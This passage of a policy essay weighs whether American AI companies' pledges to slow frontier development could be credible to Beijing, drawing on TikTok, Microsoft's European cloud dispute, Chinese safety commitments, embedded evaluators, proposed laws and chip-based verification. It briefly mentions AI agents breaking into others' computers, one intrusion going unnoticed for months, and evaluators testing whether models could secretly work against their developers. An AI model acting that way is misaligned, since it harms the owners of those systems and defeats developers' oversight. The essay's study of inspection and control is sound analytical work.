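In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. Because the law required new owners, further promises from ByteDance would not have been enough. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December, accepting the government's judgement that it could neither adequately monitor the agreement ByteDance had proposed nor trust the company to keep it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the danger to users' data. Trump then delayed enforcement for a year, until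 a joint venture led by American and allied investors took charge of American users' data and the algorithm, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%.

### Microsoft under oath

Of the four cases, Microsoft's difficulties in Europe are the most similar to those an American AI company would face in addressing Beijing, because the law that worries Microsoft's customers is American. European governments are far friendlier to the United States than China is, so an American company should probably expect at least as much doubt from Beijing.

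In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running. Its contracts had guaranteed since January that European customers' data would stay in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

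On 10 June a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach the American authorities without France's permission. He said he could not. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reported that the question concerned data from the body that buys goods and services for French schools and town halls. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reported that Microsoft's representatives told the senators the company would have to comply with a valid American order, but that no European company or public body had been affected so far.

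Carniaux's answer was easy to believe because it was bad for Microsoft's business. But it made French politicians more suspicious of the company, since he had confirmed that American law could override its promises. An AI company that admitted the US government could override its pledge might likewise gain a reputation for honesty and still fail to reassure foreign governments.

Microsoft had a good record of resisting its own government. From 2013 it fought an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* recounts that while the case was pending, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data under a valid order wherever they store it. Microsoft had kept its word at its own expense for about five years before the new law settled the dispute.

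In May 2026, Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified under oath to another parliamentary inquiry that Microsoft had never given a foreign authority data belonging to a French public-sector customer (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She pointed out that under the CLOUD Act a judge has to find probable cause before the American government can obtain the content of customers' data, and that France's cybersecurity agency can read selected Microsoft source code. Her opening statement did not address section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which, Richard notes, lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant.

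France has mostly responded by trying to make Microsoft's intentions irrelevant. A 2024 law requires state bodies to host especially sensitive data with providers that foreign laws can't reach. Providers usually prove this with a French security certificate called SecNumCloud. A Google manager told the same inquiry that his company could never obtain it because its owners are American. French companies have therefore set up services that run American technology under their own control. Orange and Capgemini own one called Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software but is physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. The defence company Thales controls another, S3NS, where Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto.

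This way of separating control from technology has gained some acceptance. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded four cloud contracts worth up to €180 million, and S3NS was among the selected providers (Berro and Ersen, *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*). Bleu and S3NS still depend on American companies for their technology, so an American export ban could presumably weaken them over time.

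Some governments have gone further. Switzerland dropped a plan to use Amazon's cloud for its national electronic identity, and the Netherlands blocked an American company from buying a Dutch firm that supports the national login system, though the government had not accused the buyer of misusing data. 24sata's *Veliko preslagivanje* reports that French ministries had until autumn 2026 to submit plans for ending their dependence on non-European technology, from antivirus software to AI. The Croatian newspaper traces this change of mood to Microsoft blocking an email account belonging to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after Trump sanctioned him. Microsoft has denied ever suspending its services to the court.

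In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would sort cloud services into four tiers of sovereignty. *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (Tech Times, 2026) argues that American companies could not legally meet the law's standards for sensitive government work. By November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and oppose such rules, according to *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms’ Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). This seems unlikely to help Microsoft argue that it is independent of Washington.

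Most European customers have nonetheless stayed with American providers. 24sata cites an estimate from a French association of IT managers that 83% of European spending on cloud services and software goes to American companies. Many customers find it slow and expensive to leave, so the figure doesn't show that they believe the promises.

### Chinese promises in Washington

Chinese AI companies have made safety promises that resemble the American ones. In May 2024 Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, joined 15 other companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only signatory from mainland China at the time. The companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them. This was a conditional promise to stop, much like the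 one in Anthropic's original policy.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that the company's advanced AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said this claim had no factual basis. The department also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which worked on the kind of testing Zhipu had promised to do, but it didn't weigh Zhipu's safety commitments in its public explanation of the listing.

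American officials didn't necessarily think Zhipu would break its promise. The promise covered a different danger from the one that concerned the department, since a company could test its models carefully, respect every threshold and still supply an army. Chinese officials could raise the same concern about the American companies that have worked for the Pentagon. They might accept that OpenAI would pause before releasing a dangerous model and still want to know what the American military was doing with the safe ones.

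Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, made a broader set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers before release, protect data and be more open about their safety work. They did not promise to stop developing a model that crossed a risk threshold, so the Seoul text is stronger on racing.

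There is little public evidence of compliance. Zhipu did not publish a safety framework by the Seoul signatories' deadline of February 2025, although some American companies also missed it. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in a peer-reviewed article in September 2025, but Anthropic has pointed out that most leading Chinese laboratories had published none. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek a failing grade for safety in the summer of 2025. It cautioned that its grades depended partly on companies publishing information about themselves, which is less customary in China.

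It is also unclear who in China would check such promises. In February 2025 a group of influential Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem designed to test frontier models independently. They thought that many of the experts involved were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed the association mostly because it wanted a place in those discussions.

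No American official seems to have publicly cited either set of commitments as a reason to relax a restriction on Chinese companies. Officials relied instead on their own tests of DeepSeek's model. They could run these tests without the company's help because anyone can download the model. Checking a promise about a model still in training would have been much harder.

Chinese promises do have one potential advantage. The Chinese government has more control over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it could probably make them all keep a promise that it had adopted as its own. American officials would then have to judge whether Beijing was sincere, but they wouldn't have to worry much about one Chinese company defying the promise while its competitors kept it. The Seoul and Alliance commitments lacked this advantage, because the companies made them without Beijing publicly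 promising the United States that it would enforce them.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of the promises in these cases concerned spying or access to data. A company can break such a promise in secret more easily than a promise to slow down, because one engineer can hide a flaw in an update, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many people who might reveal it. A foreign intelligence service has a reasonable chance of noticing that a supposedly idle data centre is busy, though it may not be able to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

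The home government's legal powers are also clearer in the cases about data. Russia, China and the United States all have laws that let officials demand information or help. Washington's power to make a company train a more capable model is much less certain, so Beijing has a weaker legal argument against an anti-racing pledge than Washington had against Kaspersky. This difference may not last, because Congress could create the missing power, as it did for data stored abroad with the CLOUD Act.

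The refusals are weaker evidence of disbelief than they look. Richard, citing France's national auditor, reports that certified French cloud services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary hosting costs a ministry €100 million and a leak to a foreign government would do €1 billion of damage. If certified hosting removes the risk, paying the extra €25 million to €40 million is worthwhile once the chance of a leak exceeds 2.5% to 4%. A minister who was 95% sure that Microsoft would protect the data could therefore still sensibly refuse to rely on it. Likewise, Chinese officials could think Anthropic was probably sincere and still decline to slow down.

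Some of the refusals also served other purposes. The French Senate's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the report of an inquiry into public purchasing, described the decision to host the national health database with Microsoft as a clear error and cited the danger from American law. It also called for governments to favour European suppliers in every sector, which would help European businesses whether or not their American competitors were a security risk. A French host, Scaleway, has since been chosen for the database, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

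But protectionism doesn't explain everything. The Senate's law committee narrowed a bill that would have kept all public data away from providers subject to foreign laws. It limited the bill to sensitive data and exempted smaller towns, because it worried about cost and about discriminating against foreign companies without a security reason. The American ban on Kaspersky likewise exempted purely informational training and consulting, although American companies sell those services too. TikTok is a more doubtful case, because Trump didn't enforce the law for a year after Congress had treated the danger as urgent, and the deal gave American investors a share of a very valuable business.

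The cases in this section make governments look more distrustful than they are, because promises that satisfy a foreign government rarely make the news. Beijing has accepted assurances from an American company. In 2021 the Chinese military barred Tesla's cars from its sites because of their cameras. Elon Musk said Tesla would be shut down if it used its cars to spy, and the company began storing data from its cars in China within the country. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association and a state cybersecurity body said Tesla's Shanghai-made models met national data rules, and some local authorities lifted their restrictions.

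Tesla was making roughly half of its cars in Shanghai, so China could have punished the company severely for breaking a promise. China also wanted the factory to succeed. It has no comparable leverage over Anthropic or OpenAI, which don't offer their models in mainland China. Of the American executives who backed slower progress in September 2026, Musk has the most to lose in China, and he was also the one who doubted that research would slow down.

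## What would make a company's promise believable to a rival government?

China has far less leverage over an American AI company than it had over Tesla, so a pledge needs other support. In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments tried or discussed outside inspectors, binding law and talks between the United States and China. Researchers have also proposed technical checks that could work across borders. Each would help with a different probability in the earlier worked example, which multiplied the chances that a company is sincere, that it resists commercial pressure, that Washington lets it hold back and that no competitor fills the gap.

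### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, mainly help show that a company is sincere and is resisting commercial pressure. A company that quietly resumed training would have to hide it from evaluators working in the same office.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR is the non-profit that had earlier examined OpenAI's monitoring. Its employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR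 can publicly dispute. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't turn them away, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

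Some evaluators also have money at stake. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a company while doing other significant business with it.

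Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, which Zvi Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
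- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomed the work but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for a foreign government, because a pledge not to race is a safety commitment.

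Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the company was retreating from what Altman had promised. One wrote that when he asked colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over access Altman had publicly offered, "nobody had a good answer".

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows some of what inspection can achieve. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement that Anthropic describes as separate from its embedded evaluators. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto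 freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

An outside inspector found that Anthropic had been speeding up while calling for slower progress. This affects how a foreign government should interpret a promise to slow down, because if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, halving it would only restore the pace of 2025.

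Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic let METR publish an awkward finding, which makes the arrangement more credible because an inspector who reports only good news is of little use. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access either.

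### Could Beijing trust American inspectors?

The people who examined Huawei's code worked for a centre that Huawei paid for, but they had British security clearance and British officials oversaw their work. China has nobody inside Anthropic, and the US government would almost certainly object if China tried to send someone. METR is a Californian organisation subject to American law, and the company it inspects chose it. A suspicious Chinese official could imagine Washington ordering METR to keep quiet about a secret project. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would also tell him nothing about other American companies or the US government's own work.

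To check a company's promise, Chinese experts could choose the questions and evaluators already inside the company could answer them. The experts might ask whether any model that Anthropic finished this year had helped to build its successor within 14 days. A yes or no would reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. A false answer would be risky because many people at the company would know the truth, and any of them might talk. Inspectors from a third country that both governments trusted could then check a sample of the answers.

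This would still leave China dependent on people it hadn't chosen, but the officials would learn much more than they can from an essay.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei proposed American legislation based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) sets out what each would involve:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
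2. Independent experts would test models, and the government could block those it considered unsafe.
3. Evaluators would work inside companies with employee-like access.
4. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If every model has to wait $w$ days before it helps build the next, a company can produce at most $365/w$ generations a year. A 90-day wait allows four generations and a 60-day wait allows six.

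Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 model generations a year. At present, this wait would make little difference. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and probably by less, because researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. A 90-day wait could lengthen it by up to 75%. The limit would matter much more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks, which is the situation a rival government has most reason to fear.

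The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presented the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei replied in effect that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It has paused the general release of new frontier models too. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay.

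If that is true, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than most of what either company stopped that summer. A company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has to respond, whereas Anthropic could have begun training in November without attracting much criticism. But Anthropic also benefited from the delay. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its shares rose about 8% on the day of the announcement. The announcement may not have caused the rise, but if investors do reward restraint, an insincere company has a reason to imitate it.

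China probably gained very little from the six-week delay, because only Anthropic announced one and it continued other research. If all American progress had stopped for that long, a follower six months behind would have closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

### What a law would add

A law against racing would improve three of the four factors at once, because it would make giving in to commercial pressure illegal, commit Washington to restraint and cover competitors. A company's sincerity would matter much less, since the company would have to comply whatever it intended. Congress could also settle the antitrust problem in the same law.

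Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that an AI law may be more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but notes that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Some supporters of regulation want to go further than Amodei, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

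Even an American law would leave Beijing with doubts. A later Congress could repeal it, and a president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the law on TikTok. If it covered only commercial developers, the Pentagon could build its own model. The law's requirements would matter too. Mowshowitz thinks risk assessments and tests would be easy to game unless lawmakers found a way to enforce them effectively.

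Amodei's proposals also have the weakness that undermined his September essay for Chinese readers. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills aimed at restraining China. An official in Beijing would see a law to slow American companies passed alongside laws to slow Chinese companies further.

American states can act without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. As passed, it requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with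 this law and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own decisions.

A state law requiring independent audits goes further than one requiring disclosure, because an auditor can compare what a company published with what it did. A foreign government could read the results instead of relying on the company's own account. But an auditor can only test a company against its own commitments or the rules that bind it, so Beijing would learn nothing about racing from a perfect audit of a company with no limit on its pace. Congress could also override state laws. Amodei opposes overriding most state safety rules and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

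### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

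The Accord covers more companies than any individual pledge and has the president's signature, so it improves the chance that Washington will tolerate some kinds of caution. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor or single way of testing. Its four commitments are about making models behave as intended, so a company could honour all of them and still develop AI as fast as before.

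| | White House Accord | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind companies? | No, the six signatories volunteered | Yes | No, and it covers only Anthropic |
| Who inspects? | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company | Evaluators with employee-like access | Six METR staff, and others with less access |
| Who can stop an unsafe model? | The company | The government as well as the company | Anthropic |
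| How long before a new model can help build the next? | No limit | Possibly 60 to 90 days | 14 days |

The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and make sure America "continues to lead the World". The group is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February 2027. Beijing would learn far more from a recommendation to limit self-improvement than it did from the Accord, but such a recommendation seems unlikely given the purpose Trump set for the group.

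### Checking across a border

Ideally, China could verify American restraint for itself, but watching a data centre from outside reveals little about what its chips are doing.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that doesn't reveal the model itself. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and collect their records. The company would have to explain each record by describing the training run it came from, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the results matched.

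Random checks can detect cheating even when inspectors examine only a few chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine $n$ chips at random, the chance that they miss all the chips used for the run is $0.95^n$. If they examine 60, that chance is below 5%, however many chips the company owns. This assumes that the records have not been falsified and that inspectors know about all the chips. A secret data centre would defeat the method, so both countries would also need a register of advanced chips.

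Chips can help with such a register by showing roughly where they are. If a chip answers a message from a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. American politicians have been interested in this mainly as a way to catch chips smuggled into China, which makes Beijing wary of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, over alleged "back doors" in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. More recent proposals would attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, so neither country would have to trust the manufacturer.

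The methods differ in what they reveal to the other side:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching power use and heat | A large data centre starting or stopping work | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | Little that satellites can't already see |
| Locating and registering chips | Smuggled or missing chips | What anyone does with them | Where a country keeps its computing power |
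| Measuring traffic between chips | Very large training runs | Training spread over many smaller sites | How a company arranges its computers |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | False accounts of declared training | Chips that inspectors don't know about | Parts of the model and its data, unless a sealed computer does the rerunning |

Both governments would need to be confident that a sealed computer was neither leaking secrets nor giving false results. Each would want to inspect the hardware closely and would worry about what the other might add to it during an inspection.

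Reinforcement learning can also be hard to detect from outside, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. The training that OpenAI paused in August was of this kind, so a foreign government might not have noticed the pause or its end.

A more basic limit is that checks on computing power can miss a company that races by improving its methods. They are good at catching one that trains a much larger model than it promised, but detecting better methods would require seeing the company's research. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival who had only counted Anthropic's chips would probably have missed it.

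The main benefit of cross-border checks is that China would find out sooner if America cheated, and could speed up again before falling far behind. The checks don't make a company more sincere or its government more tolerant.

### Match our restraint, or stay behind?

A promise can also depend on what the rival does. Amodei's condition, that American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows, rewards Chinese restraint because slower Chinese progress would widen the lead. But this incentive exists only while China remains behind.

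In a reciprocal promise, American companies would instead commit to slowing down as much as Chinese ones do. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all the relevant parties. An answer would help Beijing, because Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first doesn't apply to a pause that they join. If he still opposed it, China would know that its absence wasn't the main obstacle.

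An equal slowdown favors the country that is ahead. Suppose China is six months behind America and both countries drop to half speed. China will then take 12 months, rather than six, to reach America's current level. The gap in abilities stays the same, but America keeps each advantage for twice as long. Chinese officials who worry about locking in an American lead would be right to object.

A shared ceiling would suit China better than equal slowdowns. Both countries would stop at an agreed level of capability until they could show that going further was safe, much as Amodei's fifth principle would require of American companies. If that took nine months and China started six months behind, it would be level with the United States for the last three. For the same reason, Washington would find a ceiling much harder to accept. The two governments might have to compromise, perhaps by letting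 China catch up partway.

Rivals can sometimes match each other's restraint without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither man had agreed to inspections, but each country kept thousands of other warheads, so neither would have been defenseless if the other had cheated.

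An AI company could begin with a similarly modest offer. Anthropic, for example, might offer to extend its wait from 14 days to 30 if the leading Chinese laboratories adopted a 14-day wait. The US government would have to approve, and the company would need advice on antitrust law. The offer could also fail because nobody could check whether the Chinese laboratories were complying. But Anthropic would risk only 16 more days of delay per model, and it could find out whether anyone in China was interested.

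### What the two governments have agreed

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments planned another exchange for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, so the difference doesn't seem to have been an obstacle.

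Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the US and China could use the incident channel, each would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

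Companies also can't warn anyone about accidents they haven't discovered. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. A hotline would not have helped the victims during that time, even if they had been Chinese.

By November the American side was still describing plans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had established the dialogue and was setting up the warning channel, and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, Sputnik, Russian state media, 2026). In the reported remarks, he didn't say whether the November exchange had taken place or mention any limit on the pace of development.

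Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries' current relations allow, but he saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence. The talks are a better place than a newspaper for Chinese officials to say what terms they would accept. If the governments shared testing methods, each could also check the other's warnings by testing its own models, but neither would learn from this whether the other intended to slow down.

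### The worked example again

In the earlier example, a costly pledge left the official with an 8% chance that America would hold back because of it. Suppose that Washington then endorsed the pledge so firmly that he raised the chance of the government allowing it from 0.5 to 0.9. The result would be

$$0.66\times0.6\times0.9\times0.4\approx0.14.$$

If a law or a joint agreement also raised the chance that no competitor would fill the gap from 0.4 to 0.9, it would be

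$$0.66\times0.6\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.32.$$

Slowing down is worthwhile for China only if the gain from joint restraint is more than $(1-p)/p$ times the loss from slowing down alone, where $p$ is the chance that America holds back.

| After a costly pledge | Chance that America holds back | How large the gain must be |
|---|---|---|
| No further support | 8% | 12 times the loss |
| Washington endorses it | 14% | 6 times the loss |
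| Competitors are covered too | 32% | 2.1 times the loss |
| Inspectors also raise the company's chance of resisting commercial pressure to 0.9 | 48% | 1.1 times the loss |

If Washington endorsed it and competitors were covered, even a pledge that cost the company little would have about a 16% chance of success, twice that of a costly pledge without such support.

Cross-border checks would improve China's odds in another way. Suppose that China would normally take a year to discover that America was still racing, but that monitoring cut this to two months. If the loss grows steadily with time, it would fall to a sixth of what it was. At 14%, the gain from joint restraint would then only have to match the original loss. The official would be no more confident that America would keep its word, but he would have much less to lose by finding out. (All of these numbers remain illustrative, and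 a law would probably change several of them together.)

### Does openness help thieves?

Companies object to this inspection mainly because it could help their competitors. They worry that evaluators might take secrets to another company, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions of METR's study by saying that explaining exactly what had sped up its research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

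Much of what a rival needs to know is less sensitive than this. To check whether a company has paused, an official needs to know when it stopped, which chips it stopped using and whether it has started again. None of this would help him build a better model. Companies can also control how inspectors work. During METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI in the summer, staff accompanied the two visiting researchers, who worked on OpenAI computers that never left the premises. The company received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

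The same review shows how a company can take secrecy too far. The evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had redacted, so readers had no way to judge whether something important was missing. METR disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, and described many of them, without revealing the secrets.

Some of the evidence a rival government needs will be sensitive, especially evidence about why research is speeding up. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its records now and release the records in two years, when they would be less useful to competitors. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had altered them in the meantime. The fingerprint can't prove that the records were accurate to begin with, and two years may be too long to wait if AI is advancing quickly. But knowing that its records would eventually become public would give the company a stronger reason to keep its word.

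The other objection is that a rival who learns about a pause will exploit it. That is a risk, but a company can limit it by pausing for a fixed period and extending the pause only if others respond. A follower could gain at most six weeks on the company from a six-week pause. Keeping the pause secret would help little, because the company would lose the same amount of time and China would have no reason to slow down.

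Theft is more dangerous than either, since a government that stole the leading model could end a long American lead overnight. Companies need good security before they can safely hold back, so it makes sense that Anthropic used its six-week delay to fix security problems. But Chinese officials may not find this reassuring. If their laboratories have been catching up partly through theft, better security at Anthropic will leave them further behind, whatever pace the company sets for itself.
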